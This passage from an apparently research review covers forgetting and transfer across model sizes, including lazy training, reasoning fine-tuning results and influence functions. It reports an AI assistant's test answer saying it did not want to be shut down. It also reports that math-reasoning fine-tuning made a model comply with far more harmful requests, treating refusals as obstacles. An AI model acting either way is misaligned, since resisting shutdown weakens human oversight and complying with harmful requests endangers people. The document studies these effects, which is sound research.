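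The larger models started with better general skills, but the trade-off was the same at every size. Models that reached high accuracy in chemistry lost a substantial part of their old skills. The comparison covers only one task and one model family, and the paper plots the results as curves without a statistical test, so it could have missed a modest effect of size.

The training method made a clearer difference. In 3B models, reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on new tasks with much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended mostly on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across their language models and 96% in a small image network. Reinforcement learning trains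 on answers the model already gives fairly often, so it tends to stay close to the original model.

The researchers also used the small network to test the gradient account directly. After it had learned to classify both digits and clothing, they trained it only on digits and compared each weight update with the direction that would increase the loss on clothing fastest. Updates that changed the network's digit answers more also tended to point further in that direction.

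### Lazy training and feature learning

The results may be mixed because width reduces forgetting only when it makes training "lazy". In lazy training, a network's internal features barely change, and it learns by combining them in new ways, much like a linear model with fixed inputs. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich training, the features change to suit the task.

Width can make training lazier because a wide network can learn a task through tiny changes to many neurons. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, analyze networks in which the change in each neuron's input during training is roughly proportional to

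γ / √N

Here N is the width and γ is a constant that divides the network's output. In the common setup, γ is 1, so the change shrinks as the network widens. Each neuron in a network with 4,096 neurons per layer changes about an eighth as much as one in a network with 64 per layer. In the other setup, γ grows as γ<sub>0</sub>√N, so the change is proportional to γ<sub>0</sub> at any width.

Graldi and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths on a series of tasks under both setups. Wider networks forgot less in the first setup but not in the second. They also varied γ<sub>0</sub> directly. Below a threshold, the networks forgot little, and wider ones forgot even less. Above it, forgetting rose sharply and extra width no longer helped. Overall accuracy was highest at a γ<sub>0</sub> of about 0.1, because very lazy networks forget little but also learn new tasks poorly.

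They also derived an equation for how fast a network forgets the first of two tasks:

rate of forgetting = −Σ Δ<sub>old</sub> K Δ<sub>new</sub>

The sum runs over pairs of examples, one from each task. Each Δ is the correct output minus the network's current output, and K is the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs. If K is zero for every pair, training on the new task does not harm the old one. In lazy training, K stays almost constant, so one could predict forgetting from the starting weights. With feature learning, K changes during training, and two tasks that began independent can start to interfere.

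This account helps explain why earlier results disagreed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that increasing width reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount, but a later study found that the benefit disappeared with longer training. Graldi and colleagues repeated the later experiment and found that longer training moved the networks out of the lazy regime.

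The account may also explain why only the pretrained classifiers benefited from size. When each task in a series had 40 image classes instead of two, the network learned features from the first task that were useful for the later ones. Those features then changed little during later training, and wider networks forgot less. Pretraining could work the same way, by giving a model features good enough that fine-tuning changes them little.

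It's unclear which regime describes narrow fine-tuning of language models. If fine-tuning were lazy, the gradients of insecure code and misaligned answers would point in about equally similar directions before and after training. In the 24B Mistral model from the first section, their directions became much more similar, which hints at feature learning, though that measurement may be confounded. If fine-tuning does involve feature learning, extra width alone may not loosen this kind of coupling.

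### Reasoning skills in models from 1.7B to 14B

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of transfer across sizes in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. A 32B model wrote the solutions, which included false starts and checks. Every model trained for 640 steps at the same learning rate. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent.

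| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 |
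| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The 14B model improved on every test in the table, while the 1.7B model got worse on all of them except broad knowledge. Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable models learn general procedures, such as checking a result or trying another approach, while weaker ones mostly copy the length and style of the solutions.

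Some evidence for this comes from the training data. The 14B model's largest advantage in predicting the worked solutions was on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The 1.7B model also kept writing extremely long responses. Its responses to coding problems averaged 28,900 tokens at the end, close to the 32,768 limit, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

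But the results don't show that coupling tightens with size. The 1.7B model didn't improve at mathematics either, so it had no new skill to transfer. The other three models gained an average of 18.8 points (4B), 9.1 (8B) and 17.2 (14B) on coding, science and broad knowledge. On MATH500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems, they gained 15.4, 13.3 and 17.3 points. Relative to its MATH500 gain, the 4B model transferred at least as much as the 14B.

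Before training, the 4B model scored 14.6% on a science test where guessing gives 25%, and its answers averaged 12,700 tokens, so part of its gain probably came just from learning to finish and state an answer. The coding results, where only the 14B model gained much, are better evidence for an advantage of size.

Parameter count is also a poor guide across model families. When the researchers used worked solutions to a simple number game instead, the 14B Qwen model's MATH500 score rose from 77.8% to 91.5%, while that of InternLM2.5, a 20B model, rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%. The larger model was much weaker at mathematics to begin with, which may be why it improved so little.

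### The dip before the recovery

The same training run can show interference early and transfer later. The table follows the science scores from the mathematics experiment.

| Training step | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 37.5 | 41.8 |
| 20 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 39.2 |
| 160 | 8.1 | 27.9 | 37.9 | 52.7 |
| 640 | 9.4 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 63.3 |

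At step 20 of mathematics training, the science scores of the two larger models had fallen by 10 to 14 points, while those of the two smaller ones had risen slightly. By step 640, the 14B model had gained 21.5 points. Stopping at step 20 would therefore lead a researcher to conclude that mathematics training interferes more with science in larger models, which is the reverse of what the later results suggest. The early dip appeared in all three runs of the 14B model, which used different seeds, so it isn't random variation.

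Much of the early damage seems to come from a change in style. At step 20, the 14B model's answers to broad-knowledge questions had grown from about 850 tokens to 27,200, and its score had fallen from 61.8% to 37.8%. The model had learned to write longer answers before it could use the extra length well. As its answers became shorter again, its scores recovered.

This seriously complicates studies of forgetting that test models after a short period of training. But longer training doesn't always repair the damage. When the 8B model was trained on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, it recovered little or not at all, and its coding score fell from 29.1% to 7.9%.

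### Which training texts shape an answer

Influence functions offer another way to study coupling. They estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if a particular text appeared once more in the training data. The estimate is roughly

influence ≈ g<sub>answer</sub> · H<sup>−1</sup>g<sub>text</sub>

Each g is the gradient of a log-probability, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is the inner product of the gradients, with less weight on directions in which the loss curves steeply. For gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the plain inner product is 4. If the curvature is 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the influence is 2/4 + 2/1 = 2.5.

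In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test answer, an AI assistant said it did not want its developers to shut it down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts tended to share phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, they were about related themes, such as survival and AIs with humanlike emotions.

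Training texts also had more influence across languages in larger models. When the researchers translated test questions into Korean and Turkish, English texts that had been influential for the original question had almost no influence in the smallest model but considerably more in the larger ones. This abstraction was limited, since even in the largest model a text usually had little influence if it mentioned the relevant ideas in the opposite order from the question and answer.

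This suggests that coupling depends more on meaning as models grow. But the evidence relies heavily on reading the top-ranked texts for a small number of answers, and the rankings are approximate. It also doesn't show whether the total influence of unrelated texts rises or falls with size.

### Whether size separates useful from harmful coupling

These findings partly fit the first section's hypothesis that larger models have fewer accidental collisions and more connections based on meaning. The image-classifier results support the first half, and the influence-function and reasoning experiments give some support to the second. But the evidence for the two halves comes from different kinds of model, and the language-model results on forgetting don't fit the hypothesis well.

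The chemistry experiment in *RL's Razor* is the main difficulty for the idea that chance overlaps between features cause most forgetting. The 14B Qwen2.5 model is 2.5 times as wide as the 3B, so its overlaps should be about a third smaller if squared overlap falls as 1/m with width m. That should have given the 14B model a visibly better trade-off, but it did not. Perhaps the model used the extra width to represent more features, or perhaps most of the forgetting has another cause.

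The second explanation seems more likely to me. A model of any width answers questions on different subjects with similar length, format and tone, so fine-tuning that changes these can lower performance on every subject at once. The early dip in the reasoning experiment is a clear example.

Coupling through meaning can also be harmful. After training on the long mathematics solutions, the 14B model fully complied with 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0%. When it was trained on the same problems and final solutions without the exploratory reasoning, it fully complied with 23.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its refusals as another obstacle. They tested safety only in models of 8B and above, so it isn't known whether this effect grows with size as the coding gains did.
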